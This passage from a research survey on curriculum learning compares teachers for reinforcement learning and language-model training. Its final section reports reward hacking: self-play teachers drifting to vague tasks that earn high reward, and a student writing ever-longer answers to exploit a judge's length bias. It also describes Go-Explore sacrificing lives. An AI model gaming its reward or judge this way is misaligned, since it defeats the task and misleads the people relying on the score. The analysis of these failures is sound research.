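Further experiments tested the effect of the score separately from the rest of the method. Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, and Sampling for Learnability got worse when it used positive value loss. The exact shape of the score mattered less. A teacher that gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat the earlier methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by a smaller margin. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding mastered and impossible levels. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 worked best, and one that peaked at 0.99 did poorly. A score that ranked levels with low success rates higher, as regret does, was about as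 good as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

### Limits and later versions

Sampling for Learnability needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only where actions have predictable effects. They suggest using the variance of the return when outcomes are graded. In tasks with random outcomes, that variance would include the effects of luck, as it does for the coin flip.

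The method also requires attempts that take little time or compute. In Minigrid, the search for learnable levels took 2.2 of the 37.9 seconds in each round, because the simulator ran up to 25,000 levels in parallel and the student did not train on them. A physical robot cannot run thousands of attempts in parallel like this, and a language model has to generate a full answer for each extra attempt. The random draws must also contain some learnable levels, which Rutherford and colleagues expect to become less likely in very large task spaces.

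Mitsides and colleagues later used p(1 − p) in Dreaming in Code, citing this analysis as their reason. The score made a modest difference to the average return.

Other researchers still use regret but try to estimate it better. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) introduces an estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage and reports that it improved every environment-design method tested. *TRACED* (2025) combines a regret estimate that accounts for the environment's transitions with a measure called co-learnability. Both papers treat the older estimates as the weak point, as Rutherford and colleagues do, but they propose a different remedy.

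### Task spaces full of impossible tasks

A teacher that looks for tasks of intermediate difficulty has a problem when there are almost none at the start of training. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an early comparison of seven teachers with uniform sampling. It used the walker and stumps from Portelas and colleagues' earlier experiments, and raised the maximum stump height until almost 80% of the tracks were impossible. In other versions, half the tracks were trivial, the student twice lost everything it had learned, or the possible tracks were scattered among the impossible ones. Each teacher ran 32 times in every condition, with different amounts of advance information about the tasks.

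Goal GAN generates goals of intermediate difficulty, and in these tests it was given the return that counted as mastery. Without an initial list of easy tasks, it beat uniform sampling only in the version with many trivial tracks. ADR starts from one easy task and widens the range as the student masters the tasks at its edge. Without that starting task, it did not beat uniform sampling in any version. With full information, each method finished in the top three in three of the five tests. Uniform sampling still beat Goal GAN when the student forgot its skills, because Goal GAN adapted too slowly, and it beat ADR when the possible tracks were scattered.

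Teachers based on learning progress, such as ALP-GMM, reached about the same final results with or without such information. They also did best in Parkour, a harder environment where the student could be a walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee. The teacher was not told which. But no teacher got the chimpanzee to master more than 1% of the test tasks. The researchers trained a capable climber by restricting practice to a suitable part of the task space, so useful tasks existed and the teachers had failed to find them.

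Klink and colleagues' self-paced method did significantly worse than uniform sampling in 11 of 15 experiments. Romac and colleagues attribute this to the test tracks, which covered the whole task space evenly, whereas the method prepares a student for a target distribution concentrated around one point. Uniform sampling has an advantage in such tests because its training distribution matches the test distribution.

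### Aiming for half in language models

A success rate of one half has become a common goal in language-model training, since it maximises the variation in reward within a group of attempts. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested it in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, where one model writes programming problems and also solves them. The usual reward for writing a problem favours low success rates above zero. They replaced it with

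1 − 2|s − 0.5|,

where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem, and gave no reward when s was 0 or 1. A problem solved in four of eight attempts then earns 1, and one solved in two of eight earns 0.5.

This change lowered final accuracy on the validation problems by 2%. Another self-play system, R-Zero, had used the reward successfully, but Chae and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's gains came from its other components. They tested only one framework, with models of three and seven billion parameters. Both rewards are difficulty scores, so the result is evidence against one half being special, but it doesn't show how either reward compares with choosing problems at random.

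Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) do include uniform sampling in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They divided each of three problem sets into four levels, from trivial to hard. The sets are Blocksworld, where the model plans how to stack blocks, the number puzzle Countdown, and the competition problems of MATH. The table gives accuracy on the hard level for two small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B first and Llama 3.2 3B second.

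| Training problems | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 17.6% / 24.1% |
| Hard level only | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.1% / 9.7% | 38.2% / 7.5% |
| All levels, uniformly | 21.1% / 38.9% | 18.1% / 47.9% | 46.3% / 22.0% |
| One level at a time, easiest first | 5.8% / 0.0% | 31.5% / 11.2% | 46.7% / 28.0% |
| Success rate near one half | 13.8% / 35.8% | 17.8% / 27.5% | 48.6% / 33.1% |
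| Slow shift from easy to hard | 0.0% / 0.0% | 15.8% / 0.0% | 47.6% / 34.3% |
| Moving bell curve | 32.9% / 44.1% | 41.0% / 46.5% | 48.7% / 32.3% |

Choosing problems with difficulty scores near one half beat uniform sampling on the hard level of MATH but not on the other two levels. Its advantage was clearer on Countdown problems outside the training range, where Llama scored 18.5%, compared with 2.7% after uniform sampling.

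The moving bell curve is Parashar and colleagues' own schedule. It numbers the K levels from 0 to K − 1 and, at step t of T, picks level k with a probability proportional to

exp(−(x_t − k)² / 2σ²), where x_t = (t/T)^β × (K − 1).

The setting σ controls how widely practice spreads around the current level, and β controls how early practice shifts to harder levels. With four levels and β = 0.25, the centre is almost at the second level after just 1% of training. The aim is to give the model some early successes without letting it settle into shortcuts that work only on trivial problems.

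The table shows this schedule's best results from three settings. For Qwen, the best setting for Blocksworld scored 18.9% on Countdown, hardly more than uniform sampling. The best setting for Countdown scored 10.5% on Blocksworld, half the score of uniform sampling. Someone who could do only one run would not know in advance which setting to use.

### Mixture or order

Including easy problems can matter more than putting them first. Qwen solved no hard Blocksworld problems after training on a uniform mix of easy, medium and hard ones, but solved 21.1% when the mix also included trivial ones. In Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph tasks, the right easy examples also made the hard ones learnable without any schedule.

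*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of training order. It used synthetic arithmetic problems and logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, with difficulty set by the number of reasoning steps, quantities or characters. Six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters were trained on the easier problems and then tested on harder ones. The training schedules went from easy to hard, went from hard to easy, mixed ranges of difficulty or drew problems uniformly, all with the same number of updates.

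No schedule had a consistent advantage over uniform sampling. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, the smaller Llama model improved from 3% to 27% with uniform sampling and to 28% with an easy-to-hard order. On problems that combined at least 16 quantities, it improved from zero to 53% with uniform sampling and to 52% with the easy-to-hard order. These schedules were fixed in advance, so the experiment is weaker evidence about teachers that react to the student. Mordig and colleagues note that order might affect how fast a model learns without changing its final accuracy.

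*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a condition that helps explain the conflicting results. It measures difficulty as the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a correct solution. A curriculum uses fewer samples than direct training if and only if the total difficulty of its stages is no larger, up to constant factors, than the difficulty of the target for the starting model. If the model solves the target once in a million attempts, three stages that it solves once in a hundred attempts each need about 300 attempts instead of a million. If it already solves the target once in five attempts, three stages that it solves half the time need six attempts instead of five.

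A similar calculation shows how much a teacher can gain by selecting tasks from a mixed pool. If success rates in the pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average learnability is about 0.17, and perfect selection can raise it only to 0.25. In Rutherford and colleagues' experiments, selection raised average learnability from 0.01 to 0.22. In Mordig and colleagues' arithmetic training set, the untrained smaller Llama model's success rate ranged from 95% on the shortest problems to 39% on the longest. If problems of the same length are about equally hard for it, their average learnability is 0.19, so selection can improve little on uniform sampling there, at least at the start of training.

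### Hard for whom?

A fixed schedule also requires someone to decide in advance which problems are hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared human measures of difficulty with the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They used a model from educational testing in which a solver of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

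1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Fitting all the results together gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, where a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with this difficulty on GSM8K's school mathematics, but −0.08 on MATH. Ordering questions from easy to hard by solution length could therefore be close to random for the model being trained, which is an argument for measuring difficulty on that model.

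Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten bins by difficulty and trained models on one bin at a time. Training mostly improved accuracy on bins of similar difficulty. On much easier or much harder bins, it sometimes left accuracy below that of the untrained model. The models were trained to imitate given answers, not by reinforcement learning, so this is only indirect evidence about curricula, but it favours covering a range of difficulties.

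They also describe a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which GRPO worked best when trained on the hardest examples alone, the opposite of what Parashar and colleagues found. The results may differ partly because the two studies mean different things by "hardest". Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by a language model's own performance, and the model can sometimes solve even the hardest problems in a set. Parashar and colleagues' hard Blocksworld problems were almost impossible for both of their models, and neither learned anything from training on them alone.

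### Speed, accuracy and reach

Some recent comparisons favour adaptive selection, mostly because it speeds up training. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a second model to choose problems and reports that it matched or exceeded uniform sampling in significantly fewer training steps. Its main comparison covers 100 steps with a three-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) estimates how learnable each problem is and uses this as a fixed guide to sampling. In tests on mathematics and logic, accuracy generally rose earlier, and in most settings it plateaued at the same level or higher. LILO, too, mainly reduced the number of training steps.

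Average accuracy can also miss a change in which problems a model can solve at all. Researchers test for this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Chae and colleagues found that self-play helped when the model had few attempts, but with many attempts the original model did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum focused on problems at the edge of the model's ability improved results with 256 attempts per problem more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The share of training problems the model could not solve also fell over successive rounds, so more of them could provide a reward to learn from.

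## When a task can be learned but does not help the target

A teacher can avoid noise and choose tasks the student can learn, yet leave the student no better at the target. Sometimes this only wastes practice, as with the unrelated skill in the example of five tasks. But a curriculum can also make the student worse at the target, by giving it wrong expectations about the target's conditions or by rewarding behaviour that the target penalises.

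### Exploration bonuses outside Montezuma's Revenge

Exploration bonuses are known largely for their results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but early evidence suggested that they don't help everywhere. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested bonuses on 14 Atari games and found that they lowered the score on *Q\*bert*. The prediction model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned about the same bonus. Burda and colleagues later found that curiosity-driven agents did worse than random ones in *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*.

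*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020) tested whether bonuses tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge* help in other games. The study added each of four bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow: two kinds of pseudo-count, inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action in a small share of steps (eventually 1%) and otherwise takes the action it rates best.

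After 200 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, random network distillation and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. On six other games with sparse rewards, no bonus was visibly better than ε-greedy, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy was significantly better than every bonus. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. The table gives selected scores after 50 million frames and includes only one of the two pseudo-counts.

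| Game | ε-greedy | Random network distillation | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| *Venture* | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 62 | 5 |

*Venture* was one of the successes of random network distillation, but with Rainbow, ε-greedy alone does about as well on that game. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make bonuses redundant because it stores past experience and replays important transitions more often, even rare ones.

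The bonuses might also have done badly because *Montezuma's Revenge* was the wrong game to tune them on, so the researchers retuned two of them on five different games. The pseudo-count's lead over ε-greedy on *Seaquest* grew from 120% to 140%, but neither bonus seemed to do better on easy games outside the tuning set. The researchers also tested whether the bonuses needed more training. With a billion frames, most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and only random network distillation on *Montezuma's Revenge* improved. The researchers concede that settings chosen for the longer runs would probably have improved these results.

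Noisy Networks, which adds adjustable noise to the agent's network and uses no bonus, was the only method with a clear advantage across the 60 games.

These scores don't measure whether the agents spent their time on useless skills. A bonus can also do harm just by changing which behaviour earns the most reward. If a familiar route earns 1 point, and another earns 0.9 plus a bonus of 0.2, the agent prefers the second route until its bonus falls below 0.1.

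Later work made far more progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to places it has already reached and then explores from there. It scored so high that the game's score counter rolled over, a bug that no previous work had come close to triggering. One version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards faster, since losing a life carried no penalty. This helped in the earlier rooms, but the agent often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and another bug prevents an agent on its last life from going on from there to the next level. The researchers had to end each attempt at the first death so that the agent could progress further.

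### A driver that expects ice

A curriculum can also distort the student's estimate of how common some conditions are in the target. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the example of a self-driving car. Icy roads are rare in the target, and the ice is hard to see in advance. A teacher that favours difficult levels trains the car on many icy roads, so the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather. The researchers call this mismatch between training and target conditions curriculum-induced covariate shift.

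Suppose the car can drive fast or slowly and earns the following rewards. Ice covers 5% of the roads in the target task, but 40% of the roads the teacher chooses.

| Speed | Dry road | Icy road | Average with 5% ice | Average with 40% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | −2.0 |
| Slow | 6 | 4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The student learns to drive the car slowly because that works better on its training roads. Those roads are not typical of the target, where driving slowly earns 5.9 and driving fast would earn 8.5.

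The shift can only change the best behaviour if the student can't tell which conditions it is in. Let θ be the hidden parameter, here the presence of ice, and h everything the student has seen and done so far. The value of a policy π in the target, given h, is proportional to

Σ_θ P(θ) P(h | θ) V(π | h, θ),

where P(θ) is the frequency of each condition in the target. The curriculum replaces P(θ) with its own frequencies. If h identifies θ with certainty, only one term of the sum is left, and changing its weight doesn't affect which policy is best. This assumes that every condition in the target also occurs in training. Jiang and colleagues add that the problem doesn't arise when the teacher only varies the student's goal, as in Goal GAN, because the student can see the goal.

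Partial information may be enough to prevent harm. In the example, driving fast is better whenever the probability of ice is below one in seven. Suppose that frost is visible on 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. When frost is visible, the probability of ice is 32% at the target's frequencies and 86% at the teacher's, so driving slowly is better under both. Without frost, the probabilities are 0.6% and 7%, so driving fast is better under both. The curriculum still makes the car overestimate the risk, but the car chooses the right speed.

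Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. The student isn't told which fruit is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time, but a correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. Always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. The teacher, a version of Prioritized Level Replay, kept switching which fruit was usually correct to keep the student's regret high. Students trained by this teacher did worst of all. Uniform sampling levelled off at a return of about 1.0 because its students rarely got through all the rooms.

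### Practising on ice without expecting it

The simplest correction is to let the teacher control only what the student can observe, and to draw the hidden parameter at its target frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the fruit game, the teacher could still increase the number of rooms gradually, and students solved more complex layouts than with the other methods. But naive grounding would give the car very little practice on ice.

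Their own method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose icy roads but changes what the student learns from them:

1. The teacher picks a level, and the student chooses an action from what it observes there.
2. A belief model calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given what the student has seen so far and the frequencies in the target.
3. The algorithm draws a fictitious state from those probabilities.
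4. A simulator applies the student's action to the fictitious state, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.

Suppose the teacher chooses an icy road, and the car drives fast at the start, before it has any evidence of ice. The fictitious road is dry in 95% of cases, so the car learns from an average reward of 8.5, as in the target. After the car skids, the belief model takes the skid into account, and the car learns how to recover.

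SAMPLR assumes that the simulator can be reset to any particular state and that we know how often each hidden condition occurs in the target. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment if the simulator can't be reset this way, and estimating the frequencies from samples if they aren't known.

They tested the method in a racing simulator with invisible patches of black ice, where the car can neither accelerate nor brake. In the target distribution, ice covers about 6% of the track on average. The table gives the average return over ten runs on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits.

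| Ice on the track | Uniform sampling | Prioritized Level Replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR beat the uncorrected method in every row. The uncorrected teacher showed students less ice than uniform sampling did, probably because returns can be higher on clear tracks and regret grows with the size of the returns. The experiment therefore confirms that the shift is harmful, but the shift was in the opposite direction from the icy-road story, where too much ice makes the driver overcautious.

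Naive grounding did as well as SAMPLR on the target distribution and is much simpler. SAMPLR did better on tracks with more ice, so it is most useful when the car must also cope with rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues used a second, perfect copy of the simulator to create the fictitious states, and a learned model would probably be less accurate.

### Painting the box yellow

Showing the car more ice doesn't change how it should drive on any particular road, but other edits do change the best behaviour. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, from Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University, gives an example based on the box-pushing game Sokoban. A hidden variable U takes a new random value at each step. A quarter of the time U is 0, the box looks yellow, and pushing it onto the goal gives a reward of 10. The rest of the time U is 1, the box looks blue, and pushing it onto the goal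 gives a reward of -10. Every other move gives a reward of -0.1. The student can't see U but can infer it from the colour, so it should push the box onto the goal only when the box is yellow.

A teacher might try to simplify the game by making the box permanently yellow. This has no effect on U, so a push onto the goal now earns an average of

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5.

The best policy in the edited game is never to push the box onto the goal. A student that has learned this and returns to the original game ignores yellow boxes that would earn it a reward of 10. A teacher using regret would not detect the problem, because a student that never makes this push plays the edited game perfectly and so has no regret. A teacher using learning progress would even treat the change as an improvement.

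The problem comes from changing the colour without changing its cause. If the teacher had instead chosen moments when U was 0, the student would also have seen only yellow boxes, but pushing them would have earned 10.

### A test for safe edits

The Columbia researchers' test needs a causal diagram of the target task, in which arrows lead from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The diagram doesn't have to include any probabilities. The test works as follows:

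1. Add a marker E to the diagram, with an arrow to every variable that the teacher wants to edit.
2. Take one of the student's actions, X, and the information S that the student has when choosing it.
3. Check in the diagram whether E is independent of the rewards Y that X can affect, once S and X are known:

E ⊥ Y | S, X.

4. Repeat this for each action that the source task is meant to teach. The edit is safe if they all pass.

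Editing the starting positions of the student and the box passes because the student can see both positions, and later rewards don't depend on how they were set. Editing the box's colour fails because an unedited yellow box shows that U is 0, but a box painted yellow gives no information about U. Someone who knew about the edit would expect −5 from a push instead of 10, although the student sees the same yellow box.

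The researchers prove that if an edit passes the test, the source and target tasks have the same best decisions in any situation that a student following the best policy would reach in both. The converse need not hold, so the test may reject harmless edits. An algorithm checks each variable in turn and returns the largest set of variables that the teacher can safely edit.

Safe source tasks can still make a bad curriculum if later lessons overwrite earlier ones. In one example, a student has to make two decisions, and each of two source tasks teaches the right rule for one of them. After the first source task, the student earns an average of 0.55 in the target. The second teaches the right rule for the other decision but also changes the rule the student has just learned, so the student's average falls to 0.5. Alternating between the tasks doesn't help, because each undoes what the other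 taught.

The remedy is to work backwards. The first source task must be safe for the final decision, the next for the last two decisions, and so on, so that each task preserves the rules the student has already learned. In Sokoban, this means starting with the box next to the goal and gradually moving the student and the box further away.

The researchers tested this procedure with four curriculum methods, ALP-GMM, Prioritized Level Replay, Goal GAN and CURROT. Without it, all four failed in coloured Sokoban when they could change the colour of the box, and they also failed in a maze. The maze's goal blinked red and green at random and gave a reward 20% of the time until the student pressed a button. It then turned green and gave a reward reliably. When the procedure removed unsafe edits, all four methods succeeded in both games and did better than training directly on the target. Each result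 comes from five runs, and the researchers designed both games to contain the problem. In a less familiar environment, someone would have to know enough about cause and effect there to draw the diagram.

Current curriculum methods often assume that easier versions of a task are useful preparation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange tasks in a graph with arrows from easier tasks to harder ones. They assume that a student that has mastered one task can learn the next within a fixed amount of practice. They report better generalisation in grid mazes and a walking simulator, where the next task might just have an extra obstacle. The assumption is plausible there because an extra obstacle doesn't change the meaning of what the student sees. It would fail for the painted box, because a student that had mastered that game would have to unlearn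 the main thing it had learned.

### How often does practice do harm?

Negative transfer occurs when practice on one task makes a student worse at another. In the table of five tasks, it would appear as a minus sign in the right-hand column. The coloured Sokoban results show it clearly, but in an artificial game. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is less direct. Kordi and colleagues' language models sometimes got worse at questions much easier or harder than their training questions, but no adaptive teacher chose the training questions.

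In Jiang's racing experiments, students trained on PAIRED's simple tracks averaged a return of only 19 on the Formula One circuits, while every other method averaged at least 293. Uniform sampling, which uses no teacher, was a strong baseline, so students would have been better off without PAIRED. Jiang also tested Matiisen and colleagues' teacher, which follows learning progress, on 16 video games with separate training and test levels. Compared with uniform sampling, it significantly narrowed the gap between training and test scores in only two games and widened it in others. A wider gap means that more of what the student learned was specific to its training levels, although its test score is not necessarily lower.

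In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) looked for damage to the student's ability to keep learning. They trained students for two billion steps on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. Prioritized Level Replay produced higher returns than uniform sampling, but its students had less varied internal representations, and their predictions ranked situations less accurately by how well they would turn out. On the most complex tasks, the teacher kept giving high priority to levels that the student seldom solved and that had low learnability.

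The researchers then left the teacher's rule unchanged but limited the size of the student network's weights and had it predict returns as probabilities over a set of ranges instead of as a single number. With these changes, students trained with Prioritized Level Replay solved more tasks, and those trained with ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability also benefited. Some levels that look useless may therefore be useful to a student that is better able to learn. Obando-Ceron and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the curriculum caused the deterioration, and Prioritized Level Replay still beat uniform sampling overall.

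### The price of discovery

Researchers who favour open-ended learning answer the charge of wasted practice by arguing that such practice is necessary for discovery. Like Lehman and Stanley, they expect some stepping stones to look irrelevant beforehand.

Jiang's comparison of ACCEL and POET gives this reply some support. POET evolves a population of specialists, while ACCEL trains general-purpose students. On six extremely hard levels from POET, ACCEL's students averaged success rates between 0% and 12%. Jiang suggests that a varied population may let a curriculum explore more widely, because at least one specialist may improve where a single student would be stuck. A skill that is useless to most of the population could then help the rest make progress. Jiang also proposes searching directly for levels that are likely to lead to more useful levels later.

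But Jiang accepts that if people know the target tasks in advance, a specialist trained for each would perform best. The thesis also describes the icy-road problem as a tension between the creative potential of open-ended curricula and the need to control them when the test conditions are known.

Practising side skills can be worthwhile even if some of the practice is wasted, depending on how often those skills turn out to matter. Suppose a target needs the whole training budget, and practising a side skill uses 1% of it. If the skill has a one-in-fifty chance of halving the training that the target needs, the expected saving is also 1%, which only just offsets the practice. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected saving falls to 0.05%. We can't estimate this chance from successful runs alone, because every success has some earlier tasks behind it. We would also have to count the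 side skills that led nowhere.

To distinguish a stepping stone from a distraction, researchers could make several copies of a partly trained student. One group of copies would practise the doubtful task, and another would spend the same amount of training on the target or on a uniform mix of tasks. Both would then continue with identical training. If the task is a stepping stone, the first group may fall behind at first but should overtake the second later. If it is a distraction, the first group never gets ahead, and if it causes negative transfer, the group's performance on the target falls below its starting level.

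The second stage has to be long enough for a delayed benefit to appear. Taïga and colleagues ran a rough test of this kind on exploration bonuses, using billion-frame runs, and found a delayed benefit in only one game. The groups also have to be large. A standard calculation gives about 95 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of runs that reach the target. Most of the curriculum experiments described so far used between three and 32.

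The slow driver and the student that ignores yellow boxes have learned behaviour that is wrong for the target, so the argument from discovery doesn't apply to them as it would to a skill whose use might emerge later. A researcher can test this by restoring the true frequency of ice, or removing the edits to the colour of the box, while keeping the rest of the curriculum. Performance on the target recovered after these changes in both sets of experiments, so the original lessons had been harming it.

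## When the task generator exploits its own reward

In the painted-box game, researchers built the misleading task themselves. A teacher that writes its own tasks can produce misleading ones by chance, and it will write more of them if its reward favours them. A proxy score that works well for choosing tasks from a fixed pool can therefore fail as the reward for a task generator.

Suppose 2% of the problems that a language model writes are ambiguous, and a difficulty score gives the ambiguous problems an average of 0.9 and the sound ones 0.4. If a teacher picks the best 200 from a fixed pool of 1,000 problems, at most 20 of them (10%) are ambiguous. Suppose instead that the score becomes the model's reward, and each update multiplies the probability of each kind of problem by e^r, where r is its average score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of an ambiguous problem rise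 by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, with every update. After ten updates, about 75% of new problems are ambiguous. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend.

### Language models that write their own problems

The loop in language-model self-play usually works like this:

1. The teacher writes a problem.
2. The student, which starts as the same model, attempts it several times.
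3. A program grades the answers. If no program can, the student's most common answer counts as correct.
4. The teacher earns the most for problems of moderate difficulty, and the student earns reward for correct answers.
5. Both train on their rewards, and the loop starts again.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use short Python programs as problems, and a single network plays both roles. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. The student sees the program and one of the other two and has to work out the third, or it sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Before accepting a problem, the system runs the program to check that it works, runs it again to check that the output is the same, and rejects programs that use certain risky packages. If the student's success rate is p, the teacher earns

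1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, use no such program to check answers. Two copies of a model take turns training, and the teacher's reward is highest when the student succeeds half the time:

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. A problem with one success in eight attempts earns 0.875 under the first formula and 0.25 under the second. When Chae and colleagues put the second formula into Absolute Zero, accuracy fell slightly.

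Both methods improved their students without any human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues' best-known result started from a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in programming. Its average over programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it practised only on programs. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. Papernotes' summary *R-Zero* reports that the R-Zero method raised the average mathematics score of a four-billion-parameter model.

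### How much training the teacher adds

Three systems extend the loop to other kinds of task. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes requests that the student must carry out by calling software tools. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions about documents. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generates tool requests and logic puzzles using a growing library of instructions and checks.

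All four studies with ablations also tested a teacher that stopped learning while the student continued. The table gives average benchmark scores. The benchmarks differ between systems, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| System and starting model | Before training | Frozen teacher | Trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Tool-R0, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9 | 41.7 | 47.8 |
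| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| Skill Self-Play, Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |

The frozen teacher in SCOPE had already trained for one round, while the other frozen teachers never trained. Training the teacher helped in every row, but between half and four fifths of the total gain remained when the teacher was frozen. Much of the benefit therefore comes from practising on problems that a model can write from a prompt alone. The rest depends on the teacher maximising its reward without defeating the reward's purpose.

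### Vague questions in SCOPE

SCOPE provides the clearest measurement of a teacher exploiting its reward. The teacher reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question or a summary. A judge reads the same article and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The student sees only the task and has to search for the information. The share of criteria the student meets replaces the success rate, so the teacher's reward peaks when the student meets half of them.

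Suppose the article describes a bridge collapse, and the teacher asks for an essay on the importance of good engineering. The student meets the rubric's general criteria but misses the details from the article, so it scores about half. The teacher gets full reward for that score, even though the task gives the student no reason to look for those details.

SCOPE has two quality gates to prevent this. A task earns a difficulty reward only if it names things the student can find by searching and relates to the source article. Kwan and colleagues removed these gates in one experiment on Qwen3-8B and a penalty on long answers in another. Each run had three rounds, each with 20 training steps for the teacher and 20 for the student.

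| Version | Average score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7 |
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Without quality gates | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the gates, the teacher drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still led to moderate scores, and the tasks became increasingly alike. The student ended slightly below its starting level and 3.1 points below the student whose teacher had stopped training after the first round but kept its gates. In this experiment, training the teacher helped only with the gates in place.

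All three versions had similar scores through the second round, so an experiment that stopped there would not have shown the failure.

The length penalty counters an exploit by the student. Judges tend to give longer answers higher marks, so without the penalty the student wrote longer and longer answers. It eventually shortened its reasoning to make room for them, and training collapsed.

### How far to trust the judge

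A judge can be exploited like any other score. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 150 examples of three known weaknesses: preferences for length, neat formatting and a confident tone. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric and from 64% to 84% with one. On the examples about length, even judges with a rubric were wrong 18% to 34% of the time, which leaves errors that a student could exploit. Yu and colleagues tested the judges only on fixed examples and did not train a student against them.

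SCOPE's judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the teacher and student cannot gradually change its grading standard. The reported experiments vary the judge's size but do not compare it with a judge that keeps learning, so they don't show how much freezing the judge matters.

Kwan and colleagues' results show that writing the rubrics is the most difficult part of the judge's work. When they changed only the model that marked the answers, from four to 32 billion parameters, the average score varied by just 0.7 points. Using a four-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics, instead of one with eight billion, lowered the average by 2.8 points. The smaller model often left out facts specific to the article, so any answer on the right topic could meet the rubric's criteria, even if the marking was accurate.

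### Answers decided by vote

R-Zero labels each question with the student's most common answer, so it depends on that answer being right. These labels became less accurate over successive rounds of training, and the teacher's reward makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the student attempts it nine times.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance that the majority is correct |
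|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% |
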